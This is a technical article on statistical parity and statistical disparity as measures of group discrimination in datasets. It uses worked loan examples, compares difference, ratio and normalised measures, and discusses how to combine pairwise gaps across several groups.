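# Statistical parity and statistical disparity as measures of group discrimination in datasets

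## Groups, outcomes and rates in a dataset

A dataset of decisions has statistical parity when every group, defined by a characteristic such as sex, race or age, receives the better outcome at the same rate. When the rates differ, statistical disparity is the absolute difference between two groups' rates. Researchers use both measures to look for discrimination in loan, hiring and court records, and to check data before training a prediction model on it. Both take little computation because they use only two columns of the dataset, one for group and one for outcome, but they don't account for anything else recorded about the people.

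### Records and groups

A dataset is a list of records, one for each person. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Towards Fairness and Privacy*, write a record as a triple (x, y, z). The features x are numbers that encode facts a decision-maker might use, such as income or existing debts. The outcome y is 1 or 0. The protected attribute z is a characteristic on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. It takes one of k values, and people who share a value form a group. Comparison requires at least two groups, so k is at least 2.

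Capital letters denote the same quantities as random variables, so P(Y = 1 | Z = i) is the probability that a person in group i has outcome 1. In a fixed dataset, this is the fraction of people in group i who have y = 1, and it is called the group's rate.

Duong and Conrad keep the protected attribute z in its own column, separate from the features x. This only organizes the data, since a feature such as home address can still correlate closely with race.

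The list of protected attributes comes from outside the data. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, takes the main ones from European directives: race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality. The analyst still has to choose one of them, and the choice affects the measured disparity. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give an example with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, a gap of 40 percentage points. When the same applicants and outcomes are grouped by ethnicity, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives got the job, a gap of about 58 points.

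### Why one outcome has to be better

A difference between groups can count as discrimination only if one outcome is better for the person than another. Žliobaitė calls such outcomes "polar". For example, getting a loan is better than being refused one, a "golden client" package is better than a silver one, and an interest rate of 3% is better than one of 5%. The values of the protected attribute do not need to be ranked in this way.

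Rates can be compared between groups even when neither outcome is an advantage. Kamiran and Calders describe a team of researchers who each survey hospital patients in a different region, using vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. The researcher working around Eindhoven ticks "yes" more readily than the others, so patients there appear more anxious than patients elsewhere. The rates differ between regions just as approval rates might differ between ethnic groups, but nobody is disadvantaged. Kamiran and Calders correct for the researcher's habit with the same technique they apply to discrimination.

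In real datasets, the analyst has to decide which outcome is favourable, and the choice is not always obvious. Duong and Conrad test their method on three standard datasets. In Adult, the outcome is whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and few would dispute that earning more is better. In COMPAS, it is whether a person was arrested again within two years, so the favourable outcome is not being arrested again. In Bank, it is whether a client took out a term deposit, and the protected attribute is the client's job. Whether a term deposit benefits the client is debatable, so a gap between students and managers shows a difference in sales, but further argument is needed to show unfair treatment.

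### A loan dataset

In a hypothetical dataset, a lender has decided on 400 loan applications. The features x are each applicant's income and credit history, z is the applicant's group (A, B or C), and y = 1 means that the lender approved the loan.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| C | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
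| All | 400 | 170 | 230 | 42.5% |

Group B's rate is P(Y = 1 | Z = B) = 40/100 = 40%. The overall rate is 170/400 = 42.5%, which is the average of the three groups' rates weighted by group size (0.5 × 50% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.25 × 30%). It is higher than the unweighted average of 40% because A, the largest group, has the highest rate.

A group's rate is easy to confuse with its share of the approvals, which also depends on how many people from each group applied. Group A's rate is 50%, but it received 100 of the 170 approvals, or 59%. Group B's rate is 40%, but it received 24% of the approvals. If twice as many people from B had applied and the lender had approved 80 of the 200, B's share of the approvals would have risen to 38%, while its rate would still have been 40%.

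The three rates differ, so statistical parity fails in this dataset. The table has no column for income or credit history, so it is not enough to determine whether the lender treated anyone unfairly.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law recognises two forms of discrimination, for example in the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin. Žliobaitė applies this distinction to data.

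Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Žliobaitė's example is a property owner who will not rent to a tenant from a racial minority.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage. For example, a club that accepts only a driver's licence as proof of identity applies the same rule to every guest, but it shuts out people who cannot hold one because of a visual impairment.

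Datasets do not capture some direct discrimination. The official commentary on Britain's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) extends the term to people who suffer because they are linked to someone with the protected characteristic or because others wrongly believe they have it. The column z normally holds the applicant's own group, so if the lender refuses an applicant from A because of a spouse from C, the refusal lowers the rate of A.

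Indirect discrimination can be present in records that have no protected attribute. The standard example is redlining, in which banks refused loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods. Race was not a criterion, but the excluded neighbourhoods had far more non-white residents than average. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) uses made-up figures to show how an analyst might uncover such discrimination. Suppose that 25% of people in New York are in the bad credit class, that 95% of people in one neighbourhood are, and that census data show 80% of that neighbourhood's residents are black. Of 100 people from there, 95 are in the bad class and 80 are black. Even if the five people outside the bad class are all black, 75 of the 80 black residents are in it, which is about 94% and nearly four times the rate for the city. This calculation assumes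 that the people in the credit records have the same racial mix as the census population, which an analyst would want to check.

Deleting the protected attribute from a dataset is a poor remedy for discrimination. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, showed that this approach fails when other background knowledge is available, and Kamiran and Calders found in experiments that removing the column does not always remove the discrimination. Without the attribute, analysts also cannot compute each group's rate, because they don't know who is in the group. Žliobaitė argues that the protected attribute should be available while people build and check a model, but that the finished model should not use it to decide on a person, since that would be direct discrimination.

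Žliobaitė classifies comparisons of group rates as measures of indirect discrimination because they concern the results for whole groups, not the treatment of any one person. But direct discrimination can also affect these rates. A lender who openly turned away people from group C would lower C's rate, so the 20-point gap between A and C in the loan dataset could have come from either kind of discrimination.

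### Records, training data and model decisions

Auditors, regulators and consumer councils can compare group rates in past decisions to see whether there is something to investigate. Ruggieri and colleagues had this use in mind. The calculation is the same whether people, software or both made the decisions.

A second use is to check data before training a model on it. Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau with years of records on which candidates companies hired, in a market where companies favoured white men for senior board positions. A model trained on these records will learn the same preference and apply it to new candidates more consistently than any single recruiter could. Measuring each group's hiring rate before training gives a warning of this problem and a target for anyone who wants to alter the data.

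The third use is to check a model's own decisions. Kamiran and Calders define this separately, replacing each person's recorded outcome with the model's output. In the loan dataset, the rates of 50%, 40% and 30% describe the lender's decisions. If a model were trained on the 400 records, the gaps between groups in its approvals could be wider or narrower than the lender's. Unless a model is explicitly mentioned, Y means the recorded outcome, and rates are calculated from the records.

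### Where the terms come from

Gary Becker published his economic theory of discrimination in 1957. A debate about numerical tests for unfairness flourished after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 but had largely died out by the end of the 1970s. The measures now in use come from later, separate work in data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini started this work with their 2008 paper, *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*, whose title gave the field its name. Their 2009 paper, *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, defined measures on a table of counts like the loan table above and used statistical methods for proportions to judge whether a result was significant.

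*Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), by Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy, set the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. In 2010 Calders and Sicco Verwer gave the name "discrimination score" to one group's rate minus the other's. Kamiran and Calders called the same quantity "discrimination", an unfortunate choice because a difference in rates does not by itself establish discrimination.

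*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues), which circulated from April 2011 and came out in conference proceedings in 2012, uses the name "statistical parity". It defines parity as the condition that the people who receive a decision have the same make-up as the population as a whole. The paper does not recommend parity as a sufficient test. It gives examples in which parity holds and the result is still blatantly unfair to an individual, and proposes instead that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. *Fairness Testing* (2022) notes that "demographic parity" is another name for the same condition. *Trusting Fair Data* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) credits statistical parity to the 2009 Miami paper, but that paper framed the condition as independence, so the credit suits the idea better than the name.

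By 2015 there were many measures and little agreement among them. Žliobaitė's survey organized them, and a journal version, *Measuring discrimination in algorithmic decision making*, followed in 2017. She found that the most popular measure in the early work was the signed difference between two groups' rates, which she called the "mean difference". Nearly all the measures she reviewed were for two groups, and she described in words how to extend them to more. Duong and Conrad turned those descriptions into formulas in *Towards Fairness and Privacy*, which they presented at a conference in 2023 and posted online in 2024. They call the absolute difference between two groups' rates "statistical disparity".

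The symbols changed along with the names.

| Work | Protected attribute | Favourable outcome | Name for the gap between two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders | S, with values b and w | + | discrimination (signed) |
| Žliobaitė | s | y⁺ | mean difference (signed) |
| Duong and Conrad | z | y = 1 | statistical disparity (absolute) |

Duong and Conrad use z for the protected attribute, while Žliobaitė uses it for an explanatory variable, such as level of education, that might account for part of a gap between groups.

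## Statistical parity and the absolute difference that measures departures from it

If the loan dataset held only groups A and C, statistical parity would be the single equation P(Y = 1 | Z = A) = P(Y = 1 | Z = C). For k groups, Duong and Conrad write a chain, P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = … = P(Y = 1 | Z = k), which means that every pair of groups has equal rates. An analyst has to check only the k − 1 equalities in the chain, because if A's rate equals B's and B's equals C's, then A's equals C's.

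### Equal rates and independence

Parity holds exactly when the outcome Y and the protected attribute Z are statistically independent, meaning that the probability of any pair of their values is the product of the separate probabilities. If every group has the same rate r of favourable outcomes, the overall rate is also r, because it is a weighted average of the group rates. The probability that a person belongs to group i and has the favourable outcome is then P(Z = i) × r = P(Z = i) × P(Y = 1). The same argument with 1 − r covers the unfavourable outcome. Conversely, if Y and Z are independent, then P(Y = 1, Z = i) = P(Y = 1) × P(Z = i), and dividing by P(Z = i) shows that every group has the rate P(Y = 1).

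Independence is symmetric, so Dwork and colleagues could define parity by the make-up of the people who receive a decision. Under parity, learning that someone got a loan gives no information about that person's group. In the loan dataset it does give information, because a quarter of the applicants belong to C, but C accounts for only 30 of the 170 approvals (18%) and for 70 of the 230 refusals (30%).

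### Why exact parity is rare

Real records almost never satisfy the equation exactly, and sometimes they cannot. At the lender's overall rate of 42.5%, parity would require 85 approvals in A and 42.5 in each of B and C. With groups of 200, 100 and 100, exact parity is possible only when the total number of approvals is a multiple of four. With 170 approvals, the smallest possible gap is one percentage point, for example when the lender approves 85, 43 and 42 people. With just two groups, of 101 and 100 people, the rates match only when the lender approves everyone or no one.

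Even when exact equality is arithmetically possible, chance differences in who applies will usually prevent it. Duong and Conrad add that exact parity becomes less probable as the number of groups grows. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* that, even in a fair prediction model, the error rates for two groups are "almost never exactly the same".

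Nearly every dataset would therefore fail a yes-or-no test of parity. Such a test would also treat a lender one loan short of parity the same as a lender who turned away an entire group, so analysts need to measure the size of the gap.

### The absolute difference

Duong and Conrad define the statistical disparity between groups i and j as

δ(i, j) = |P(Y = 1 | Z = i) − P(Y = 1 | Z = j)|.

In the loan dataset, δ(A, B) = 0.10, δ(B, C) = 0.10 and δ(A, C) = 0.20. The lender would have had to approve 20 more of C's 100 applicants to match A's approval rate.

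Each rate lies between 0 and 1, so the disparity does too. It is 0 when the rates are equal and 1 only when everyone in one group has the favourable outcome and nobody in the other does. The order of the groups does not matter, since δ(A, C) = δ(C, A). Counting refusals instead of favourable outcomes also gives the same disparity, because (1 − p) − (1 − q) has the same size as p − q. The refusal rates are 50% in A and 70% in C, which are also 0.20 apart.

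The disparity also obeys the triangle inequality, δ(A, C) ≤ δ(A, B) + δ(B, C). A's rate minus C's equals (A's minus B's) + (B's minus C's), and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. In the loan dataset the two sides are equal (0.20 = 0.10 + 0.10) because B's rate lies between the other two. The inequality also means that if an auditor finds that the rates of B and C are each within 0.05 of A's, they can be at most 0.10 apart.

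The statistical disparity is a distance in the mathematical sense, except that two different groups can be at distance 0, because it compares only their rates. Dwork and colleagues use a more general distance between two probability distributions, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible outcomes. With two outcomes, these differences are equal, so the total variation distance equals the statistical disparity. It also works for outcomes with more values, such as golden, silver and bronze client packages, but it ignores their ranking.

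### What the sign was for

The absolute value discards the direction of the gap. The disparity between A and C would still be 0.20 if their rates were swapped, with C at 50% and A at 30%. Early papers kept the sign, and some later ones do too. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of methods for making models fairer, defines the "statistical parity difference" as one group's rate minus the other's. By contrast, the "demographic parity difference" function in Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for checking models, returns an absolute value, according to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention each author followed.

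A signed difference is easiest to interpret when the analyst knows in advance which group is likely to be disadvantaged. Duong and Conrad took absolute differences over all pairs to avoid presuming which group is unprivileged. This is sensible for attributes such as the client's job in the Bank dataset, where no group is the obvious candidate. Signed differences can also cancel when added. In the loan dataset, A minus B is +0.10, B minus C is +0.10 and C minus A is −0.20, so the total is zero, as it would be for any three rates. Signed differences are also unsuitable for minimisation, because an algorithm instructed to make A's rate minus C's as small as possible will go past zero to −0.20 and beyond, whereas the absolute difference is smallest at parity.

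The order of subtraction is also easy to get wrong. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide for working data scientists, subtracts the general group's rate from the protected group's, the reverse of Žliobaitė's order. It then borrows Žliobaitė's method of rescaling the difference and gives 1 as the score for maximum discrimination, but with its order of subtraction, complete exclusion of the protected group would score −1.

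An analyst who looks only at the absolute difference can miss an overcorrection, because a gap that goes from +0.05 to −0.05 keeps the same absolute value. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, tried a repair method called massaging on the Adult data. Before training a model, the analyst changes the labels of some men from high income to low, and those of the same number of women from low to high, until the training data has no gap. At some settings, the resulting model favoured women.

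Žliobaitė's survey advises against mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, partly because it has no sign. Statistical disparity has the same problem, but it is easily solved by reporting both rates beside the disparity, since they are already needed to calculate it.

### Other measures of the same gap

An analyst can also compare A and C by taking the ratio of their rates or odds, or by dividing the difference in rates by the largest possible difference.

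| Measure | Calculation for A and C | Value | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical disparity | 0.50 − 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | (0.50 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.50) | 2.33 | 1 |
| Normalised difference | 0.20 / 0.65 | 0.31 | 0 |

The ratio of 0.60 means that an applicant from C was 60% as likely to get a loan as an applicant from A. US regulators use this ratio, with four-fifths as their benchmark. Its inverse is 1.67. Ratios range from 0 to 1 on one side of parity and from 1 to infinity on the other. Taking the smaller of the two ratios, which *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* calls the p-rule, removes this imbalance but, like the absolute value of the difference, doesn't show which group was favored.

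Unlike the difference, the ratio depends on which outcome the analyst counts. For refusals it is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. Whether a high or a low ratio signals harm can also depend on the outcome. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates fairness adjustments on eight datasets. In one, the outcome is passing the bar exam, so a ratio below 0.8 is bad for minority applicants. In the two lending datasets, the outcome is a predicted default, so a ratio above 1 is bad.

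The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds of approval are 0.50/0.50 = 1 in A and 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 in C, which gives an odds ratio of 2.33. Medical and social researchers like this measure because logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, yields it directly. If the analyst counts refusals instead of approvals, the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. People tend to misread 2.33 as meaning that applicants from A were 2.33 times as likely to get a loan, when they were 1.67 times as likely.

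The normalised difference comes from Žliobaitė's paper on accuracy and fairness. It is the signed difference divided by d_max, the largest difference possible given the overall rate and the group sizes. Žliobaitė illustrates this maximum with a queue in which every member of the favoured group stands ahead of everyone else, and compares it to an evacuation of the Titanic, presented as fictional, in which first-class passengers board before third-class passengers until the boats are full.

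The formula follows from the queue. Let π be the overall rate and α the favoured group's share of the people. If π is no larger than α, the favourable outcomes run out inside the favoured group, whose rate is π/α while the other group's is 0. The gap is π/α. If π is larger than α, everyone in the favoured group succeeds and the other group shares what is left, so its rate is (π − α)/(1 − α). The gap is then 1 minus that rate, which simplifies to (1 − π)/(1 − α). The applicable expression is always the smaller of the two, so

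d_max = min(π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α)).

Groups A and C together have 300 applicants and 130 approvals. If all 200 of A's applicants had been ranked ahead of C's, A would have received all 130 loans, for an approval rate of 65%, and C would have received none. The first expression, P(Y = 1)/P(A), is (130/300)/(200/300) = 0.65, and the second, P(Y = 0)/P(C), is (170/300)/(100/300) = 1.70. d_max is the smaller of the two, 0.65, so the actual gap of 0.20 is 31% of the largest possible gap.

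The normalised difference lacks some of the simple properties of the plain difference. It depends on the number of applicants as well as on the rates. If A had had 50 applicants and 25 approvals, the rates would still be 50% and 30%, but d_max would rise to 0.95 and the normalised difference would fall to 0.21. The normalised difference also violates the triangle inequality. It is 0.10/0.70 = 0.14 between A and B and the same between B and C, and these add up to 0.29, which is less than the 0.31 between A and C.

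The formula also works only if the analyst has correctly identified the favoured group. If all of C's applicants had stood first in the queue, C's rate would have been 100% and A's 15%. A's rate minus C's would then have been −0.85, and dividing by 0.65 would have given −1.31, which is below the lower limit of −1 listed in Žliobaitė's survey. The analyst would have had to recalculate d_max with C as the favoured group.

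### Žliobaitė's simulation

The case for normalising is that a plain difference can shrink merely because the overall rate has moved towards 0% or 100%. If nobody gets a loan, or everybody does, the gap is zero. Žliobaitė found this effect in the Adult data, where 24.7% of people have a high income and the rate for men is 0.199 above the rate for women. A logistic regression model trained without the sex column predicted a high income for 20.1% of people, with a gap of 0.176. By the plain difference, the model was slightly fairer than the data, but the normalised difference rose from 0.544 to 0.596 because the largest possible gap had shrunk by a greater proportion than the actual one.

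The survey tests the measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. Each run starts with 10,000 records. Every record gets a random score between 0 and 1 and a random group, either protected or regular (Žliobaitė's term for everyone else), so there is no discrimination at first. To plant a level of 50%, for example, the program picks half the records at random, sorts them by score and reassigns their group labels so that the regular group has the highest scores. It then gives an outcome of 1 to the highest-scoring records and 0 to the rest, in whatever proportion the experiment calls for. Žliobaitė averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting. A good measure should return the planted level.

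The plain difference measured discrimination poorly when groups or outcomes were unbalanced. In the most striking case, where 90% of people were in the protected group and 90% of outcomes were favourable, the plain difference could stay near zero even when discrimination was close to total.

The result follows from the formula for d_max. With π = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the two expressions are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and d_max is the smaller, 0.11. The regular group has 1,000 members, the protected group has 9,000, and there are 9,000 favourable outcomes. If the regular group goes first, all 1,000 of its members succeed, and 8,000 favourable outcomes remain for the protected group, a rate of 89%. All 1,000 people who lose out are in the protected group, yet the gap is only 11 points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a common research convention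 under which a difference below 0.1 is broadly acceptable. If 92% of the outcomes had been favourable, d_max would have been 0.089, so even total priority for the regular group would have fallen below that threshold.

The normalised difference recovered the planted level at every setting, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the simulation defines discrimination by the same queue as the formula. If a fraction t of the records is in full priority order and the rest are mixed at random, the expected gap is t × d_max, so dividing by d_max must give t. The simulation does show how far the plain difference can stray from the planted level, if one accepts the queue as the right idea of discrimination.

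Ratio measures did worse, and all of them grew quickly when favourable outcomes were scarce. The ratio and the odds ratio were both very sensitive to imbalance. Žliobaitė reports that with 10% favourable outcomes and 90% of people in the protected group, the ratio measures indicated high discrimination when there was almost none in the data. In that setting, a planted discrimination level of 10% gives expected favourable-outcome rates of 19% for the regular group and 9% for the protected group, so the difference is 0.10 and the ratio is 0.47.

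The survey recommends the normalised difference in general, and the plain difference when groups and outcomes are close to balanced, since it is simpler to calculate. It recommends against using ratios at all, because of their sensitivity and because one unit of discrimination on a ratio scale does not equal one unit of reverse discrimination, which makes large comparisons between methods hard to interpret.

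### When favourable outcomes are rare

Yeh and colleagues give the opposite advice, recommending the ratio unless an application gives a particular reason to prefer the difference. They asked five sets of authors who had used one of these measures in training a model why they had chosen it. All five had used the difference, simply because earlier papers had.

Their main example is a model that predicts violent crime. If it wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as high-risk, the difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but Black people are twice as likely to suffer the error. The same arithmetic applies to a scarce benefit. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the disparity is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.50. With rates of 50% and 49%, the disparity is again 0.01, but the ratio is 0.98. Among 10,000 applicants from each group, the lower-rate group gets 100 fewer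 loans in both cases, but it gets 100 instead of 200 in the first case and 4,900 instead of 5,000 in the second.

Yeh and colleagues show that 1 minus the smaller ratio, which is 0 at parity, equals the absolute difference divided by the larger of the two rates. For A and C, this quantity is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. Since no rate exceeds 1, dividing by the larger rate can never reduce the difference, so any upper limit on the ratio-based quantity also limits the difference. The reverse does not hold. If both rates lie between 1% and 10%, a difference of 0.01 can correspond to a ratio anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. If they lie between 40% and 70%, the ratio must be between about 0.976 and 0.986, so the choice of measure hardly matters.

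Yeh and colleagues also drew 1.5 million logistic regression models at random for each setting on two datasets, one of criminal records and one of political statements. When the models' inputs did not include the group, the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates stayed small, but the ratio-based quantity still ranged from 0 to 1. A model could thus meet a limit on the difference without any effort to make it fair. They advise anyone who uses the difference to report the ratio too.

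The two recommendations conflict because they define a large gap differently. In Žliobaitė's example with rates of 19% and 9%, only a tenth of the queue is out of order, so the discrimination counts as slight. But a protected person has less than half the chance of a regular one, so the ratio does not exaggerate the gap that person faces. For scarce benefits, the ratio seems to be a better measure of what an applicant faces, while the difference is a better measure of how many people a change would affect.

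However, a ratio is informative only for the rare outcome. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 98% of the other, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99 and the ratio of refusal rates is 0.50. Dwork and colleagues define a distance that uses both outcomes. For each outcome, it divides the larger rate by the smaller, then takes the natural logarithm of the larger of the two ratios. Rates of 2% and 1% are 0.69 apart on this scale, as are rates of 99% and 98%, while rates of 50% and 49% are only 0.02 apart.

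### Cutting a numeric outcome

When an analyst converts a numeric outcome, such as income, into yes or no by choosing a threshold, the disparity depends on the threshold. Suppose the lender scored every applicant from 0 to 100 and approved those with 60 or more, and the scores in A and C were distributed as follows.

| Lowest score approved | Rate in A | Rate in C | Disparity | Ratio | Normalised difference |
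|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 70% | 48% | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 6% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The applicants and their scores are the same in every row. If the lender raised the cutoff score from 60 to 80, the disparity would appear to improve, falling from 0.20 to 0.04, but the ratio and the normalised difference would both get worse.

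Changing the threshold can even change which group is favoured. If one group has incomes of 10,000, 20,000, 60,000 and 70,000 dollars and another has incomes of 30,000, 35,000, 40,000 and 45,000, then half of the first group and all of the second are above a threshold of 25,000 dollars, but half of the first and none of the second are above a threshold of 50,000. The disparity is 0.50 at both thresholds, and only the sign of the difference, which the absolute value drops, would show that the favoured group had changed.

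The best-known case is the Adult dataset, which Barry Becker and Ron Kohavi prepared from a US census survey, dividing income at 50,000 dollars. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a review of the data that fairness researchers use, calls this threshold very high and warns that some numerical results on Adult may be an artefact of it. *FairTest* (2015), which describes a tool for finding such gaps, found 88% of Black people and 75% of white people in the lower income class, and 89% of women and 70% of men. The disparities are 0.13 by race and 0.19 by sex. The ratios between the groups' shares above the threshold, 0.48 by race and 0.37 by sex, look much more severe because few people in any group are above it.

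Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, recovered the original incomes from the census source. The median in 1994 was 26,000 dollars, and 50,000 dollars was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. They then moved the threshold from 6,000 to 70,000 dollars, trained a new model at each step and measured how far its predictions departed from parity. Both the departure and the accuracy lost by enforcing parity varied substantially with the threshold. The loss of accuracy was much larger near 25,000 dollars than near 50,000. Ding and colleagues conclude that the usual threshold of 50,000 dollars understates the problem in many cases.

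A threshold at the median is a less arbitrary default, and *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), an audit of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses it for income before trying others. In Adult, nobody received or lost anything by being above or below 50,000 dollars. A lender's cut-off, however, is part of the loan decision, so the disparity at that point reflects what happened to the applicants.

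Analysts can also measure parity without splitting a numeric outcome at a single threshold. Fairlearn's documentation defines parity for a numeric outcome as every group having the same share of members at or above every possible threshold. Žliobaitė's survey describes a single-number alternative, the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random member of one group has a higher value than a random member of the other, counting ties as half. It equals 0.5 at parity. For a yes-or-no outcome it equals 0.5 plus half the signed difference, or 0.60 for A and C, so it adds no information, but for incomes it needs no threshold. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) compares the whole distribution of predicted incomes in each group, using the logarithm of income for adults in California. Its test with white, Black and Asian adults also searches for the pair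 of groups with the largest gap.

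## More than two groups: summing the pairwise differences or taking the largest

A statistical disparity compares two groups, but many protected attributes have more than two values. The Bank dataset, for example, has twelve job categories, which form 66 pairs. An analyst who wants one figure for the whole dataset has to choose which groups to compare and how to combine the results. Both choices can greatly change the figure.

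### Which groups to compare

Žliobaitė borrowed ideas from machine learning research on prediction with more than two categories and listed three sets of comparisons. The analyst can compare every pair of groups, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Comparing each group with everyone outside it takes k, and comparing each group with one reference group takes k − 1. For the twelve jobs in Bank, that means 66, 12 or 11 comparisons. The loan dataset gives these gaps:

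| Comparison | Gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | A and B 0.10, B and C 0.10, A and C 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each group against the rest | A 0.15, B 0.03, C 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Each group against A | B 0.10, C 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each group against B | A 0.10, C 0.10 | 0.10 |

Using a reference group assumes the analyst knows which group sets the standard. Žliobaitė's reference is the "regular" group, and according to the survey, analysts with several protected groups typically compare each with the most favoured group. Duong and Conrad describe the same option as a comparison with the unprivileged group. In the loan dataset, the largest gap is 0.20 if the reference is A, which has the highest rate, or C, which has the lowest. It is only 0.10 if the reference is B, because the analyst never compares A with C.

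Comparing each group with the rest needs no reference group, but it assumes that the other groups can sensibly be treated as one, and the result depends on group sizes. For C, the rest is A and B combined, with 140 approvals among 300 applicants, or 46.7%. If B had 1,000 applicants and 400 approvals, the rate for the rest would fall to 41.7% and C's gap would shrink from 0.17 to 0.12, even though no group's own rate changed.

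These shortcuts can understate the widest gap by at most half. Suppose the highest and lowest rates are R apart. Any reference rate and the overall rate both lie between them, so each is at least R/2 from the highest or the lowest. The rate for everyone outside a group is at least as far from the group's rate as the overall rate is, because the overall rate includes the group. The largest gap is therefore between R/2 and R with any of these benchmarks.

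Comparing one group with all the others merged has no such guarantee. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists this among several ways to extend parity measures to more than two groups. With A as the privileged group, this comparison gives 0.15 for the loan dataset. But if B's rate were 70% and C's 30%, the merged rate would be 50%, the same as A's, and the measured gap would be zero even though B and C were 40 points apart. The paper also lists the average of the separate gaps to the privileged group, which would be 0.20 here.

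Merging categories can shrink the measured gap in practice too. On a student dropout dataset, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) reports a demographic parity gap of 0.172 using a measure that handles all the categories at once, and gaps between 0.074 and 0.137 in six calculations that compared one category with the rest combined. The paper deals with several outcomes as well as several groups, so merging groups may not be the only reason the gaps were smaller.

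Comparing every pair of groups requires the fewest assumptions, but it treats all pairs equally. The gap between B and C counts as much as the gap between A and B, even if lenders have historically favoured A.

### The sum, the average and the maximum

Duong and Conrad define three ways to combine the pairwise disparities:

- The summed disparity is the total of δ(i, j) over all pairs, with each pair counted once.
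- The average disparity is the summed disparity divided by the number of pairs, k(k − 1)/2.
- The maximal disparity is the largest δ(i, j) among all pairs.

In the loan dataset, the disparities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 give a sum of 0.40, an average of 0.133 and a maximum of 0.20. With only two groups there is one pair, so all three measures are equal.

The maximal disparity equals the highest rate minus the lowest. Duong and Conrad (2024) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* that this saves computation. A program only has to find the highest and lowest rates, so the work grows in proportion to the number of groups, k, instead of k².

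The sum has a similar shortcut. When the k rates are sorted from highest to lowest, the rate in position i is added in its k − i comparisons with the groups below it and subtracted in its i − 1 comparisons with the groups above it. Its multiplier in the sum is therefore (k − i) − (i − 1), or k + 1 − 2i. For the loan dataset the multipliers are 2, 0 and −2, so the sum is 2 × 0.50 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.40.

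B's rate is multiplied by 0, so it has no effect on the sum as long as it stays between the other two. If the lender had approved 30% of B's applicants, both B and C would have been 20 points behind A, while at 50% only C would have been behind. The sum is 0.40 and the maximum is 0.20 in both cases.

### Limits on the sum

The summed and maximal disparities both depend only on the gaps between neighbouring rates. Sort the k groups by rate from highest to lowest, and let gₘ be the drop from the m-th rate to the next. The maximal disparity is the total of all the drops. The drop gₘ separates the m groups above it from the k − m groups below it, so it is part of the gap for m(k − m) pairs. The summed disparity is therefore the total of m(k − m) × gₘ over all the drops.

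The multiplier m(k − m) is smallest at either end of the list, where it is k − 1, and largest in the middle, where it is k²/4, rounded down if k is odd. It follows that

(k − 1) × maximal disparity ≤ summed disparity ≤ ⌊k²/4⌋ × maximal disparity,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The sum is at its lower limit when one group stands apart and all the others have the same rate. It reaches the upper limit when the groups form two equal camps, or as nearly equal as an odd number allows.

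For three groups, the sum of the pairwise differences is always twice the largest difference, so it adds no information. For four groups, the sum is between three and four times the largest difference, so the two measures can rank datasets differently. Suppose lenders P and Q each have four groups of 100 applicants.

| Lender | Rates | Maximal disparity | Summed disparity | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
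| P | 30%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Q | 30%, 30%, 48%, 48% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

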